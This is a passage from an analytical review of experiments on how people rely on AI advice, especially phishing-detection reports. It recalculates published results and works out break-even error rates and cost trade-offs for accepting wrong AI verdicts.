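In the experiment closest to having people judge before they see the AI's answer, 86 people each judged 120 pairs of photographs. They judged 40 pairs alone and 40 with the AI's answer beside the photographs. For the other 40, they answered first, saw the AI's answer only if it disagreed with theirs, and could then change their minds. The table shows how people did with each kind of advice, calculated from the published percentages.

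| Final answers | AI's answer shown with the photographs | Own answer first, AI shown only if it disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Right overall | 92.3% | 93.2% |
| Wrong when the AI was right | 6.0% | 4.3% |
| Wrong when the AI was wrong | 28% | 38% |

The overall difference was not statistically significant, but the differences in the other two rows were. Judging first helped people use correct advice but made them do worse when the AI was wrong, the opposite of the remedy's intended effect.

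When the AI was wrong, 26% of the answers people gave before seeing its advice already contained the same mistake. These people saw no disagreement and had no chance to reconsider. Another 12% of first answers were right, but the person switched after the AI contradicted them. When the AI's answer appeared from the start, the error rate was 28%, barely higher than the 26% before any advice.

In Kokje and colleagues' study, people who judged before seeing the AI's advice did worse on the AI's errors than people in the other condition. This result needs repeating, since the AI was wrong about only nine of the 120 pairs. The researchers still conclude that delayed advice could reduce over-reliance. They point out that the judge-first condition did better when they excluded cases where the first answer matched the AI's mistake. That comparison is unfair, because it removes people who were wrong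 on their own from one condition and leaves them in the other.

The same researchers also tested letting people ask for advice. In an experiment with 80 people, participants asked to see the AI's answer on about 27% of the pairs where they had the choice. They were more likely to follow it when they had asked for it than when it appeared automatically, probably because they asked when they were unsure. Overall accuracy hardly changed. With email, people may also not notice an optional report. Most of Zheng and Becker's participants didn't know about a button for checking an email until the researcher pointed it out, although those who used the final version generally found it helpful.

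### Comparing how often people switched

In the SmishX study, people also answered before seeing the report, and most of those who had recognised the planted attack still changed their minds. In the pathology study, wrong AI advice overturned a correct assessment in 38 of 560 cases, or about 7%. An assessment counted as correct if it was on the right side of a 25% tumour-cell threshold used in genetic testing. The AI's advice also corrected 29 wrong assessments.

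The 7% and SmishX's 75% have different denominators, so they don't show that pathologists resist bad advice ten times as well as phone users. The 7% is a share of all 560 assessments made with the AI, including those where its advice was right and those where the expert had been wrong to begin with. The 75% counts only people who were right at first and then read a wrong explanation.

| Study | Right at first, then saw wrong advice | Switched to the wrong answer | Switches as a share of all judgements with advice available |
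|---|---|---|---|
| SmishX, second study | 24 | 18 (75%) | 18 of 550 (3.3%) |
| Face matching, own answer first | 192 | 31 (16%) | 31 of 3,440 (0.9%) |
| Pathology | Unknown | 38 | 38 of 560 (6.8%) |

The pathologists did worst in the last column, which mostly reflects how often the AI was wrong. It was wrong in roughly one case in 11 for SmishX, one in 13 for face matching, and far more often in pathology, where its cell detection made substantial errors on about half the images. The second column of numbers measures how well people kept a right answer, and the face-matching participants did much better on this than the SmishX participants.

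Several differences could explain that gap. SmishX gave a written argument for its verdict, while the face-matching AI output only "match" or "mismatch". The SmishX result also comes from a single, unusually difficult message.

The pathology study is also a weak test of judging first. After two weeks, the experts had probably forgotten many of their original estimates, so they had no recent answer to defend. Some of the 38 reversals might have happened even without the AI, since a small change in an estimate can cross the 25% threshold.

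Judging first probably helps most when people feel sure of their answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analysed 206 cases in which a person's first answer to a visual reasoning problem differed from the AI's. Higher confidence in the first answer was associated with 42% lower odds of adopting the AI's answer, after adjusting for which answer was right. The analysis covered only 27 people, and the researchers had not planned it in advance. If the pattern holds for phishing, it would protect wrong first answers as well as right ones, because people's confidence is a poor guide to whether they have judged an email correctly.

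People who judge an email before seeing the report may still not examine it properly. Someone might glance at a familiar logo for two seconds and answer "legitimate" without reading the sender's address. If the report then wrongly classifies the email as safe, it will confirm their mistake.

### Making people read the link

Another approach is to make people examine the evidence itself. In *URL Inspection Tasks*, Lain, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2025) tested small puzzles that appear when someone clicks a link in an email. In one, the person picks the site's domain from a list. In another, they highlight it within the address, and in a third, they type it out. If the answer does not match the real domain, a warning shows both and lets the person choose whether to continue.

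People can discover the trick by answering wrongly. Given the address "paypal.com-login.com", many people would highlight "paypal.com", where they think they are going. The warning then tells them that the link leads to "com-login.com". With a misspelt address such as "googie", people who retype the name tend to spell it correctly, which also triggers the warning.

The study had 2,673 participants in the United States, Germany and Japan. The main results come from 1,573 Americans who managed an office worker's inbox with 11 legitimate and three phishing emails. The researchers compared the puzzles with two simpler designs. One displayed the address and asked people to confirm, and the other had them drag pieces of the address into place, a task they could not get wrong.

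| What happened after a click | Phishing links visited | Legitimate links visited |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 74% | 91% |
| Address shown, with a request to confirm | 57% | 88% |
| Pieces of the address dragged into place | 61% | 89% |
| Inspection puzzle | 35% | 82% |

Showing people the address helped, but the puzzles helped more. Dragging the pieces into place, without having to say where they thought the link led, worked no better than a plain confirmation. The puzzles therefore seem to help partly because they make people compare the real destination with the one they expected. Typing was especially effective against misspelt domains, where it cut the share of phishing links visited from 79% to 17%.

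The puzzles typically took six to ten seconds. They also made people more suspicious of legitimate mail. Participants reported 17% of the legitimate emails with links, compared with 9% in the group that saw nothing extra. Lain and colleagues say the drop in performance on legitimate email was not statistically significant, but nearly twice as many reports would noticeably add to a help desk's work.

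In the stopping example, a puzzle could restart the search. The reader who opened the report first had stopped at 1.3%. If a puzzle then reveals the mismatched link, the probability rises to 7.3%. That is above the 2% limit, so the reader also checks the sender, which raises the probability to 39%. This assumes the reader gives the mismatch its full weight. An anchored reader might dismiss the warning because the report has already labelled the email safe. Lain's participants saw no automated verdict, so the experiment did not measure how often that would happen.

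The puzzles also depend on people knowing the right domain. Every phishing address in the study imitated a service such as PayPal or Microsoft. In infrastructure phishing, the attacker uses a domain they have registered. A recipient who has never dealt with the supposed company could copy that domain correctly, see no warning and continue to the attacker's page.

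## What makes people follow or reject a wrong report

Most of the SmishX participants who had recognised the planted attack changed their answer after reading the wrong explanation, but a few kept it. Part of this difference must come from the readers, who vary in what they know about suspicious links and how much they trust software. The report matters too, because its designer decides how firmly to state the verdict and how much reasoning to show.

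### Firm and tentative wording

In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) looked at how firmly a chatbot phrased its advice. Thirty-four people judged six emails, three alone and three with a chatbot built on Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023. In a second task, 24 people with a computer science background looked for intrusions in network traffic records, judging two alone and two with an assistant built on GPT-4.

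The phishing conversations contained 138 questions and answers. The chatbot was right in 79% of its answers, wrong in 9% and inconclusive in 12%. About half the answers stated a definite conclusion, and people were more likely to follow those (β = 1.57, p = 0.026). In a logistic regression, that coefficient means the odds of people following a definite answer were about 4.8 times (e^1.57) the odds of them following a tentative one. If people followed half of the tentative answers, for example, they would follow about 83% of the definite ones.

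The chatbot chose its own wording, so this is only a correlation. It may have sounded surer about obvious phishing emails, where people would probably have agreed with it anyway. The 138 answers also came from only 34 conversations, and answers within a conversation are likely to be similar, so they are weaker evidence than 138 independent answers would be.

| Cases in each task | Phishing (34 people) | Network intrusion (24 people) |
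|---|---|---|
| Switched from a wrong answer to correct advice | 14 | 14 |
| Switched from a right answer to wrong advice | 3 | 5 |
| Kept a wrong answer despite correct advice | 8 | 6 |

The chatbot's advice corrected many more answers than it made wrong, mostly because it was usually right. When correct advice contradicted a wrong answer about an email, people rejected the advice in 8 of 22 cases (36%). The table can't be used to calculate how often people rejected wrong advice, because it leaves out those who kept a right answer when the chatbot disagreed. The three switches from a right answer to a wrong one could therefore mean that people rejected most of the wrong advice or hardly any of it.

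Tariq and colleagues conclude that confident wrong answers misled people and that people sometimes ignored correct answers that sounded cautious. That is plausible, but people changed their answers for the worse only eight times across both tasks. The phishing results may also be weak evidence of how people respond when a model wrongly calls an email safe. When the model classified the emails alone, it flagged all three phishing emails and two of the three legitimate ones, so much of its wrong advice was probably false alarms.

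An experiment on lie detection seems to contradict the finding about wording. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) showed 373 people short statements about events such as a car accident or an operation, along with the verdicts of a made-up AI lie detector. Each verdict appeared on a slider from −50 (very confident the statement was a lie) to +50 (very confident it was true), and participants answered on an identical slider. The more confident the verdict was, the further people's answers were from it, especially when the verdict was that the statement was a lie.

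The slider could produce much of this pattern. Suppose someone ignores the detector and rates every statement at +10. Their answer is 15 points away from a hesitant accusation of −5 and 55 points away from a confident one of −45, although the detector's confidence had no effect on them. A better test of whether confidence puts people off would be to count how often their answers fell on the opposite side of zero from the verdict. The result is therefore weak evidence against the idea that firm wording persuades.

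### Reasons that expose an error and reasons that hide it

The reasons given with the planted SmishX error persuaded people to accept it. In the experiment by Bogani and colleagues, however, people who saw which features the software had detected did better on misclassified emails than people who saw only the verdict (68% against 55%). One difference is that readers can compare a list of features with the email, while a short argument for the verdict includes only evidence that supports it.

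An explanation can also make a verdict easier to doubt when its reasons conflict with that verdict. One participant in the intrusion task thought a record showed an attack. The assistant called the record normal but pointed out some mildly suspicious values. The participant noticed the conflict and kept their own answer. Their comment doesn't show which answer was right.

In *Can Large Language Models Automate Phishing Warning Explanations?*, Cau, Desolda and colleagues (2025) tested two styles of explanation on a false alarm. Their 750 participants thought they were trying out a new email program. The inbox held 14 emails, two of them phishing. Clicking a phishing link opened a warning, which participants could obey or ignore. Clicking a link in one legitimate email also opened a warning, and this was the false alarm.

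Some warnings described a suspicious feature of the email. Others were counterfactual, meaning they described what would have made the email look safe, such as a link whose visible text matched its real address. Two LLMs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, each wrote both kinds. A fifth group saw feature explanations written by experts.

| Explanations written by the two LLMs | Went on to the phishing site | Went on to the legitimate site |
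|---|---|---|
| Suspicious feature | 11.0% | 14.1% |
| Counterfactual | 12.0% | 10.0% |

By the paper's own standard, counterfactual explanations did slightly worse on false alarms, though the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.288). Going on to the site is the right decision when the alarm is false, and the methods section counts more clicks there as better. The abstract nevertheless presents the 10.0% as an advantage of counterfactual explanations.

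Comparing the columns shows that people turned back almost equally often whether the warning was right or wrong. If we treat turning back as answering "phishing", these rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.15 with feature explanations and −0.1 with counterfactual ones. So neither style of explanation helped people tell a false alarm from a real one.

The false alarm may have worked so well because the reason attached to it was accurate. The link's visible text did differ from its address, as it does in any email with a "click here" button. A reader who checked would have found the mismatch, and to reject the warning would have needed to know that it proves very little. The warning was also easy to obey in the test because nobody needed the page behind the link. An employee who has to open an invoice would have more reason to question it.

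Two other models that Cau and colleagues tried, Llama 3.2 90B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, failed to produce any explanation for the false alarm, so the researchers left them out. In a working product, that kind of failure could be useful, because if a model cannot justify another program's verdict, the verdict may be worth rechecking.

Adding an explanation to a warning can make people more likely to obey it. Cau and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Greco and co-authors in which an added explanation cut the share of people who went on to a phishing site from 20.8% to 11.8%. If explanations have the same effect on false alarms, they will also drive more people away from legitimate pages. Cau and colleagues' own experiment can't show whether they do, because every warning in it had an explanation.

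It also had no false all-clear, because these warnings appear only when the software suspects something. Bogani's experiment varied the explanation on one false all-clear, but averaged the result with that of a false alarm. Little is therefore known about how different reasons affect belief in a false all-clear.

It may also matter whether people think the reasons come from a person or an AI. In one experiment, 465 people judged phishing emails with a decision aid. Giving the aid's reasons helped when the aid was presented as a person but not when it was presented as an AI. Feedback increased trust in every version of the aid. Greater trust helps only if the aid is reliable, so a better goal is to bring trust closer to the aid's real reliability. Chen and colleagues reported that feedback did this for their phishing detector.

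### Telling people to be sceptical

In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) tested whether telling people to be careful reduces over-reliance, using four experiments with 131 people in total. Participants sorted 216 images into two categories, first alone and then, at least a day later, with advice from a supposed AI. Depending on the experiment, the images were abstract shapes or a mixture of photographs and AI-generated pictures. The advice was about 90% accurate at first, fell in steps to 75%, 60% and 45%, and then returned to 90%.

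Before the second session, one group read that the AI was very good at the task but could make errors, and that they should use it. The other group also read that some errors could be obvious to people, that human intuition was a useful guide to the rest, and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI.

| Share of answers | Told to be sceptical | Not told |
|---|---|---|
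| Matched the advice when it was wrong | 44.2% | 46.0% |
| Matched the advice when it was correct | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| Changed from a right answer in the first session to match wrong advice | 34.3% | 34.8% |
| Changed from a wrong answer in the first session to match correct advice | 74.4% | 74.1% |

The instruction barely changed what people did. A difference between the groups should have been likely, since the other group's text actively encouraged people to use the AI.

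A separate analysis of each person's sensitivity found that the AI's help raised d′ slightly less in the sceptical group (0.85) than in the other (0.89). Correct advice raised it by about 1.4 in the sceptical group and 1.5 in the other, a gap that was probably not chance. Wrong advice lowered it by 0.64 and 0.68, a difference that could be chance. The abstract describes the sceptical group's result as worse performance, which is strong wording for such a small gap, and in one of the four experiments the instruction seemed to help. The evidence that the instruction did not help overall is much stronger than the evidence that it did harm.

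The instruction may have failed because people read it only once, before judging 216 images. Peters and Scharlau cite an experiment by Bo and colleagues in which a disclaimer that stayed on the screen reduced over-reliance. Similarly, in Marcoccia's film experiments, people more often declined to answer when a reminder of the money at stake appeared with every question. But people pay less attention to a warning once they have seen it many times, which weakens a permanent notice.

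Participants rated their trust in the AI five times during the session, but the paper gives contradictory accounts of the results. According to the abstract, trust rose and distrust fell after the advice got worse. According to the discussion, trust fell and distrust rose. A summary by TRR 318, a research centre at Paderborn University, also reports a fall in trust and adds that trust did not return to its original level when the advice improved. A fall is more plausible, but the published statistics don't show which account is correct. The coefficient for trust is positive, which would normally mean a rise given the weights listed in the paper, but the text interprets it as a fall.

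The effect on performance is clearer. With the AI's help, participants had a sensitivity (d′) of about 2.0 before the bad period, 1.3 to 1.4 during it and 2.0 afterwards. They apparently kept using the advice much as before, whatever they thought of it. An organisation that surveys employees about their trust in a phishing tool could therefore learn little about how they use it.

### Attitudes people bring with them

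In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues asked 295 people to judge whether each of 80 faces was a photograph of a real person or an AI-generated image. The participants received guidance that was right exactly half the time. One group was told the guidance came from other people, and the other was told it came from an AI.

Participants judged correctly about 76% of the time when the guidance was right and 57% when it was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 66%, almost the same as the 67% that people in an earlier study achieved without guidance, because the benefit of correct guidance and the harm of wrong guidance cancelled out. Whether the guidance was said to come from people or from an AI made no clear difference to accuracy or to how often participants followed it.

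Among people with AI guidance, those who worried less about AI had a lower d′, by about 0.19 for each point on a five-point scale. The average d′ for everyone with AI guidance was 0.87, so this is a noticeable gap.

As Pearson and colleagues define it, d′ measures how well people separated good guidance from bad, though they interpret it as the ability to tell real faces from synthetic ones. They counted a hit when the person and the guidance were both right and a false alarm when both were wrong, so in either case the person's answer matched the guidance. The criterion c therefore measures how readily people followed guidance of either kind. The percentages above give a d′ of about 0.87 and a c of about −0.26, close to the published averages of 0.90 and −0.28, which supports this interpretation.

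On that reading, the result is more relevant to automated reports than it first appears. Attitudes to AI had no detectable effect on c, so people with fewer worries about AI did not follow it noticeably more often, but they were worse at choosing when to follow it. This is a correlation, and people who paid less attention to the task might also worry less about AI. A second set of questions, about AI's benefits, did not predict d′.

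In *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers to detect deepfake*, Fu and Hanaki (2024) asked students to estimate how much of a news article an AI had generated. The students could revise their answers after seeing an estimate from ChatGPT, other students or linguists. They relied more on sources they already believed in, and gave ChatGPT's advice more weight than other students' advice. Their estimates improved mainly when the advice was good and they used it.

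When the advice was far from a student's first estimate, the student was more likely to change that estimate but moved it a smaller share of the way toward the advice. Someone who must call an email phishing or legitimate can't give an answer in between, so a partial shift would show up only in their confidence, unless it was large enough to reverse the answer.

### Skill and training

People who know a task well may be harder to mislead. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. They then saw a recommendation from a supposed AI or human analyst and could change their answer.

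In the easier trials, where the aircraft's identifying features were visible, cadets switched to wrong AI advice 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. Those percentages seem to include trials in which the advice was correct. In trials with wrong advice, the predicted rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores.

The study's other headline figure, how often people rejected correct AI advice, is less reliable. Kahn and colleagues report rates of 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public, and conclude that cadets were just as averse to algorithms. But they define following advice as switching to it. With 702 people, five easy trials each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there should be about 1,560 such trials in all. The published total for the public is 1,592, so it must include trials in which the AI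 agreed with the person's first answer. Someone who was right, saw that the AI agreed and kept their answer would then count as having rejected correct advice, which makes these rates poor measures of under-reliance.

The difference in following wrong advice looks real, but its cause is unclear. West Point teaches cadets about AI, and the researchers suggest that this made them better judges of it. But the cadets also identified 77% of aircraft correctly in practice trials, while the public identified 52%, which is hardly better than guessing. People who are guessing have good reason to accept advice. The difference in following wrong advice remained after the adjustment for practice scores, but five practice trials are a crude measure of skill. The public also took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time AI tools had become much more familiar.

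Cadets paid more attention than the public to how well tested an adviser was. They changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the adviser, human or AI, had supposedly been extensively tested, and 4.6% when its testing was still under way. The figures for the public were 11.7% and 11.4%.

If skill explains most of the cadets' advantage, teaching employees to read a web address would protect them from a wrong phishing report better than a general course about AI would. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to one kind of training or the other and then showing both groups the same wrong reports.

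### Rejecting advice that is right

The lie-detection experiment shows the opposite failure, in which people rely too little on an accurate detector. Loconte and colleagues correctly told some participants that the detector was 89% accurate. On the researchers' measure, the detector scored 0.90, but the people who saw its verdicts scored only 0.76.

These scores are areas under the curve (AUCs), not percentages of correct answers. In this experiment, the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement is rated more truthful than a randomly chosen lie. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. Participants would have scored 0.90 by copying the detector's slider every time, so their adjustments made the ratings worse.

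The experiment had no group without a detector, but earlier research found that unaided people spot lies at close to chance. The advice probably helped these participants a great deal, even though they did not get its full benefit. A second detector was only 54% accurate, and people who received its advice were 57% accurate, a difference that was not statistically significant. Loconte and colleagues also cite an experiment by Kleinberg and Verschuere that found a larger loss. Software judged 69% of statements correctly by itself, but accuracy fell to chance when people could adjust or overrule its judgements.

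Participants resisted the detector most when it called a statement a lie, moving the rating an average of 19 points towards the truthful end of the scale. They moved it about 5 points the other way when the detector called a statement true. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people assume honesty by default and dislike accusing someone wrongly. Overconfidence may have contributed, since participants who thought they were better than the AI at detecting lies departed further from its verdicts. Participants also had no financial reason to be accurate.

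In phishing detection, people can instead distrust reports that a message is safe. Participants in the first SmishX study, who expected phishing, mostly rejected correct explanations when these cleared a legitimate text. In an ordinary inbox, where most messages are genuine, people may behave more like the lie-detection participants and dismiss a correct alarm about an email that seems to come from a colleague.

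### Why more scepticism can mean more mistakes

A measure that makes people doubt wrong reports usually makes them doubt correct ones too, unless it also helps them tell the two apart. Signal detection theory can describe this trade-off if, like Pearson and colleagues, we count following a correct report as a hit and following a wrong one as a false alarm.

Suppose a reader follows 90% of correct reports and 60% of wrong ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.03. A new warning makes them more sceptical but no better at telling correct reports from wrong ones, so d′ stays the same. If they now follow only 40% of wrong reports, they will follow about 78% of correct ones.

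Out of 1,000 reports of which 95% are correct, the results would be as follows.

| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong reports followed (of 50) | 30 | 20 |
| Correct reports rejected (of 950) | 95 | about 208 |

The warning prevents ten mistakes and causes about 113. That could still be worthwhile if the ten would have been successful attacks and the 113 were deleted newsletters. The trade-off gets worse as the software improves, because readers have more correct reports to wrongly reject and fewer wrong ones to catch.

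In Peters and Scharlau's experiments, the same calculation gives a d′ of about 1.2 both for people told to be sceptical and for people who were not. The instruction did not help people recognise bad advice. At most, it made them slightly less willing to follow advice, whether good or bad.

In Bogani's experiment, showing the detected features appears to have worked better, because it helped people when the software was wrong without visibly worsening their judgement in other cases. This result is consistent with an increase in sensitivity, which requires giving readers information that differs between correct and wrong reports.

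### More cautious all-clears

Wang and colleagues propose replacing SmishX's plain all-clear with a message that says there is too little evidence and directs the user to the official website or app. The proposal is untested, and the other experiments give reasons for both hope and caution.

Results from Tariq and colleagues suggest that tentative wording makes people less likely to follow advice. If so, fewer people would accept a false all-clear, but correct all-clears would also help them less. In the first SmishX study, plain explanations raised accuracy on legitimate texts from 59% to 89%. If tentative wording halved that gain, people would misjudge about 26% of legitimate texts instead of 11%. Some readers might not mind the uncertainty. One of Tariq's participants found the chatbot indefinite but was content, because they wanted information to make the decision themselves.

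Cautious wording on an all-clear would be more useful if it varied with the evidence. If every all-clear carried the same caution, readers could not tell which ones to doubt. For the planted message, SmishX could have displayed a note that it had no official site to compare with the link, which would have given readers a reason to doubt that all-clear. It could have kept firmer wording for messages whose links lead to the verified site of a company they name.

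Attackers could still get the firmer wording by supplying good evidence, such as the matching domains in infrastructure phishing. If a report decided how cautious to be by checking such evidence, it would sound most certain about some of the emails designed to pass those checks.

Advice to use the official website can protect people even if they believe a wrong verdict. Someone who types their bank's address avoids a fake link even if they think it is real. The advice is less useful for an unfamiliar service, because a search for the official site might lead to the attacker's page.

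To test the proposal, researchers would need to randomly assign plain or cautious wording to reports on the same messages. They would also need to include correct all-clears as well as false ones, because if every all-clear were false, any wording that reduced trust would look like an improvement.

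## When a wrong report is worse than no report

The claim that a wrong report is worse than none can mean that people judge that particular message less accurately than they would have alone, or that people who use the tool do worse over all their messages than people who don't. The first can be true without the second. In the second SmishX study, accuracy fell by about 36 points on the planted attack but rose by about 18 points over all eleven texts, because the other ten explanations were right.

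*Phishing User Guidance*, the summary of the experiment by Saka and colleagues, warns that wrong advice "can do more harm than good". This supports the claim that a wrong report on a single message can be worse than no report. Whether people should do without the advice also depends on how often it is wrong and how much it helps when it is right.

### What a wrong report adds and takes away

Someone with no report still has the email and what they know about the sender. They may use both badly, but no wrong verdict is influencing them, and if unsure they can phone the supplier or ask the help desk.

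A false all-clear gives the reader misleading evidence, which they have good reason to take seriously if the tool is usually right. It can lead them to stop checking before they reach the sender's address, as in the stopping example. It can also remove the doubt that would have made them ask someone, much as wrong AI advice almost eliminated "I don't know" answers in the film experiments.

Correct reports may also prepare people to accept a wrong one. In the first SmishX study, where every explanation was right, participants rated their trust in AI at 3.5 out of 5 beforehand and their trust in SmishX at 4.3 afterwards. The two questions were about different things, so the rise is hard to interpret. More worryingly, Wang and colleagues also found that participants' confidence in their own ability to detect phishing rose from 3.4 to 3.6, although they were more accurate only with the tool's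 help. Their unaided answers were no better in the second half of the session than in the first.

### A poor adviser, with and without disclosure

In one lie-detection experiment, having an AI tool was worse overall than having none. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, gave 545 people transcripts of *To Tell the Truth*, an American game show from the 1950s in which three contestants claim to be the same person and only one is telling the truth. Participants read five transcripts and guessed who was genuine in each. They then saw an AI's guesses and could keep their own answers or switch. They could earn a $3 bonus for being right.

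The guesses came from GPT-4, which had been right on 56% of 132 transcripts. The researchers chose three sets of five transcripts so that GPT-4 was right on one, two or three of the five. About half the participants learned GPT-4's score on their set before deciding whether to switch. The others learned nothing about its accuracy.

| AI's accuracy | Did participants know it? | Switched to the AI's answer | Final accuracy | Change from first answers (points) |
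|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | 22% | 26% | −5 |
| 20% | Yes | 14% | 25% | +0.4 |
| 40% | No | 24% | 38% | −2 |
| 40% | Yes | 17% | 44% | +2 |
| 60% | No | 25% | 48% | about +10 |
| 60% | Yes | 23% | 46% | about +10 |

The 5-point fall and the two 10-point rises were statistically significant. People who had the worst AI without knowing it would have done better if they had never seen its guesses. On average, people who didn't know the AI's score expected it to be right about three times out of five, whichever version they had, so all three groups switched about equally often. Those who knew that the AI had scored one out of five switched less, and their accuracy did not fall.

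The evidence that disclosure helped is weaker than the table might suggest, because final accuracy with the worst AI was almost the same in both groups (26% and 25%). Before either group knew an AI was involved, the uninformed group's accuracy was about 31% and the informed group's was about 25%, so the uninformed group had more correct answers to lose. The case for disclosure therefore depends on how much each group's accuracy changed and on the informed group's lower rate of switching.

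The disclosure was also unusually specific, because participants learned the AI's score on the transcripts in front of them. The maker of a phishing detection tool can publish its average accuracy on past messages, but not its accuracy on a new attack.

People are unlikely to notice that an adviser is poor if nobody tells them which answers were right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed reasoning questions with an LLM that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. When participants learned after each conversation whether they were right, an LLM with a record of correct advice persuaded them 67% of the time, while one with a record of wrong advice persuaded them 21% of the time.

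Without feedback, the figures were 38% for the assistant that had been right and 48% for the one that had been wrong. Jones and colleagues treat the two as equally persuasive. Their questions were hard (average accuracy was 47% in a preliminary test, with two possible answers), so participants were unlikely to know enough to spot bad advice. Some phishing errors are easier to spot, but an employee who accepts a false all-clear may get no feedback for months, if ever.

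### The break-even error rate

To decide whether a tool is worse than none overall, we need to weigh its right reports against its wrong ones. Let g be the gain in accuracy from a right report and l the loss from a wrong one, both measured against the unaided baseline. If a share e of the reports are wrong, the average change in accuracy is

change = (1 − e)g − e × l

The tool breaks even when the gains and losses cancel out, so that (1 − e)g = e × l. Solving for e gives the break-even error rate:

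e* = g / (g + l)

If a wrong report does as much harm as a right one does good, the harm and good cancel out when half the reports are wrong. If a wrong report does three times as much harm as a right one does good, they cancel out when 25% are wrong. If right reports don't help at all, any harmful error makes the tool worse than no report.

In the second SmishX study, correct explanations raised accuracy from 70.6% to 94.0%, so the gain g is 0.234. With a loss of 0.36 on the planted message, the break-even error rate e* is 0.234 / (0.234 + 0.36), or about 39%. The same calculation works for the Microsoft trial, but attacks and legitimate emails need separate rows because the verdicts affected them so differently.

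| Messages | Gain when right (points) | Loss when wrong (points) | Break-even error rate | Error rate in the study | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmishX, all texts in the second study | 23.4 | 36 | 39% | 9% | +18 |
| Microsoft trial, attacks | 6 | 29 | 17% | 20% | −1 |
| Microsoft trial, legitimate emails | 21 | 6 | 78% | 5% | +20 |

The SmishX loss is a rough figure from one unusually difficult message. People recognised 83% of ordinary phishing texts unaided. If a false all-clear on an ordinary phishing text also changed the minds of three quarters of the people who had recognised it, the loss would be about 62 percentage points and the break-even rate about 27%.

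The gain from correct explanations also varies. In the first study, it was only 14 points on phishing texts alone, because people were already good at recognising them. With a 36-point loss, that gives a break-even error rate of 28%. SmishX made errors on 1.2% of the real messages its developers tested, far below any of these thresholds. So the tool as tested was much better than no explanation, even though the planted explanation did a lot of harm.

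The Microsoft result is closer. At the trial's 20% miss rate, detection changes by 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 29, or −1 point. Analysts who saw the verdicts caught about as many attacks as those who didn't, but judged legitimate emails far more accurately, so accuracy over the whole queue rose by about 15 points.

That 17% threshold is very uncertain. The 6-point gain was not statistically significant, and its rough 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 19. The break-even rate would be about 40% if correct alarms add 19 points, and zero if they add nothing. The 29-point loss may also be partly due to the sorted queue. The trial therefore can't show whether a 20% miss rate is above or below the true threshold for attacks.

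Older research on automation suggests a rule of thumb in the same range. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023) cites a review by Wickens and Dixon, which found that aids tend to lose their benefit when they are right less than 70% of the time, a break-even error rate of about 30%. The AI in the paper's own experiments was right exactly 70% of the time. Without explanations, it did not change people's accuracy compared with working alone, as the rule would predict, but a version with explanations improved it. So whether a tool helps can depend on how it presents its output as well as on its error rate.

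*Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) uses signal detection theory to explain why tools less sensitive than their readers are the most likely to do harm overall. Suppose a reader has a sensitivity (d′) of 1 and a tool has 0.5. If the reader gives the tool the right weight, the two together reach about 1.08, barely better than the reader alone. If the reader trusts it far too much, performance falls towards 0.5. With a tool at 2, the best combination is about 2.06, and even a reader who always follows the tool ends up near 2.

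Blind trust is therefore dangerous mainly when the tool is worse than its user. Meyer and Kuchar assume that the user and the tool have independent information, which is often untrue when both look at the same link. They also point out that people in many earlier experiments gave aids too little weight. This mistake does almost no harm when the tool is weak.

Using an aid also takes time, and the break-even formula accounts for this only if the experiment does. *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (2013) describes an aid that is right 70% of the time. The user accepts half its advice, regardless of whether it is right. When they reject the advice, they have less time to solve the problem themselves and get only 40% of those problems right. Their overall accuracy is 55%, so someone who could have reached 60% alone would do worse with the aid, even though it is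 more accurate than they are.

### When a missed attack costs more than a false alarm

Accuracy counts every mistake equally, but a stolen administrator password does more harm than a deleted newsletter. Bono weighted attacks four times as heavily as legitimate emails, but an organisation can choose a ratio that reflects its own losses.

If 200 of 1,000 reported emails are attacks, as in the trial, the changes in the table imply that analysts who see the agent's verdicts would catch about two fewer attacks than unaided analysts and correctly clear about 157 more legitimate emails. The verdicts therefore do net harm only if missing an attack is more than about 79 times as bad as wrongly flagging a legitimate email. At the trial's four-to-one ratio, they are clearly worth having.

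The ratio could plausibly exceed 79 for an account that can approve large payments. But that figure depends heavily on the finding that analysts missed two more attacks, which the trial measured imprecisely. By a rough calculation, detection could have fallen by as much as 12 percentage points or risen by as much as 10. With a 12-point fall, analysts would miss 24 more attacks, and the verdicts would do net harm at any ratio above about 7. If detection rose, the verdicts would be worth having at any ratio.

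Costs should also change how readers use each verdict. If correct answers cost nothing, the standard formula that Meyer and Kuchar use becomes

β* = [(1 − P) / P] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

Here P is the chance that a message is an attack, and β* is how strongly the evidence must favour phishing before the reader should answer "phishing". An agent like the one in the trial clears 95% of legitimate emails and 20% of attacks, so its all-clear should multiply β* by 95/20 = 4.75, however harmful a miss is.

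If 20% of emails are attacks and a miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm, β* is 0.04 without a verdict and only 0.19 after an all-clear. A reader with no other evidence should still treat the email as phishing, or at least keep checking. An organisation could therefore let staff act on an all-clear for routine mail but require a separate check before a large payment.

### Attacks that reach people because they pass the tool

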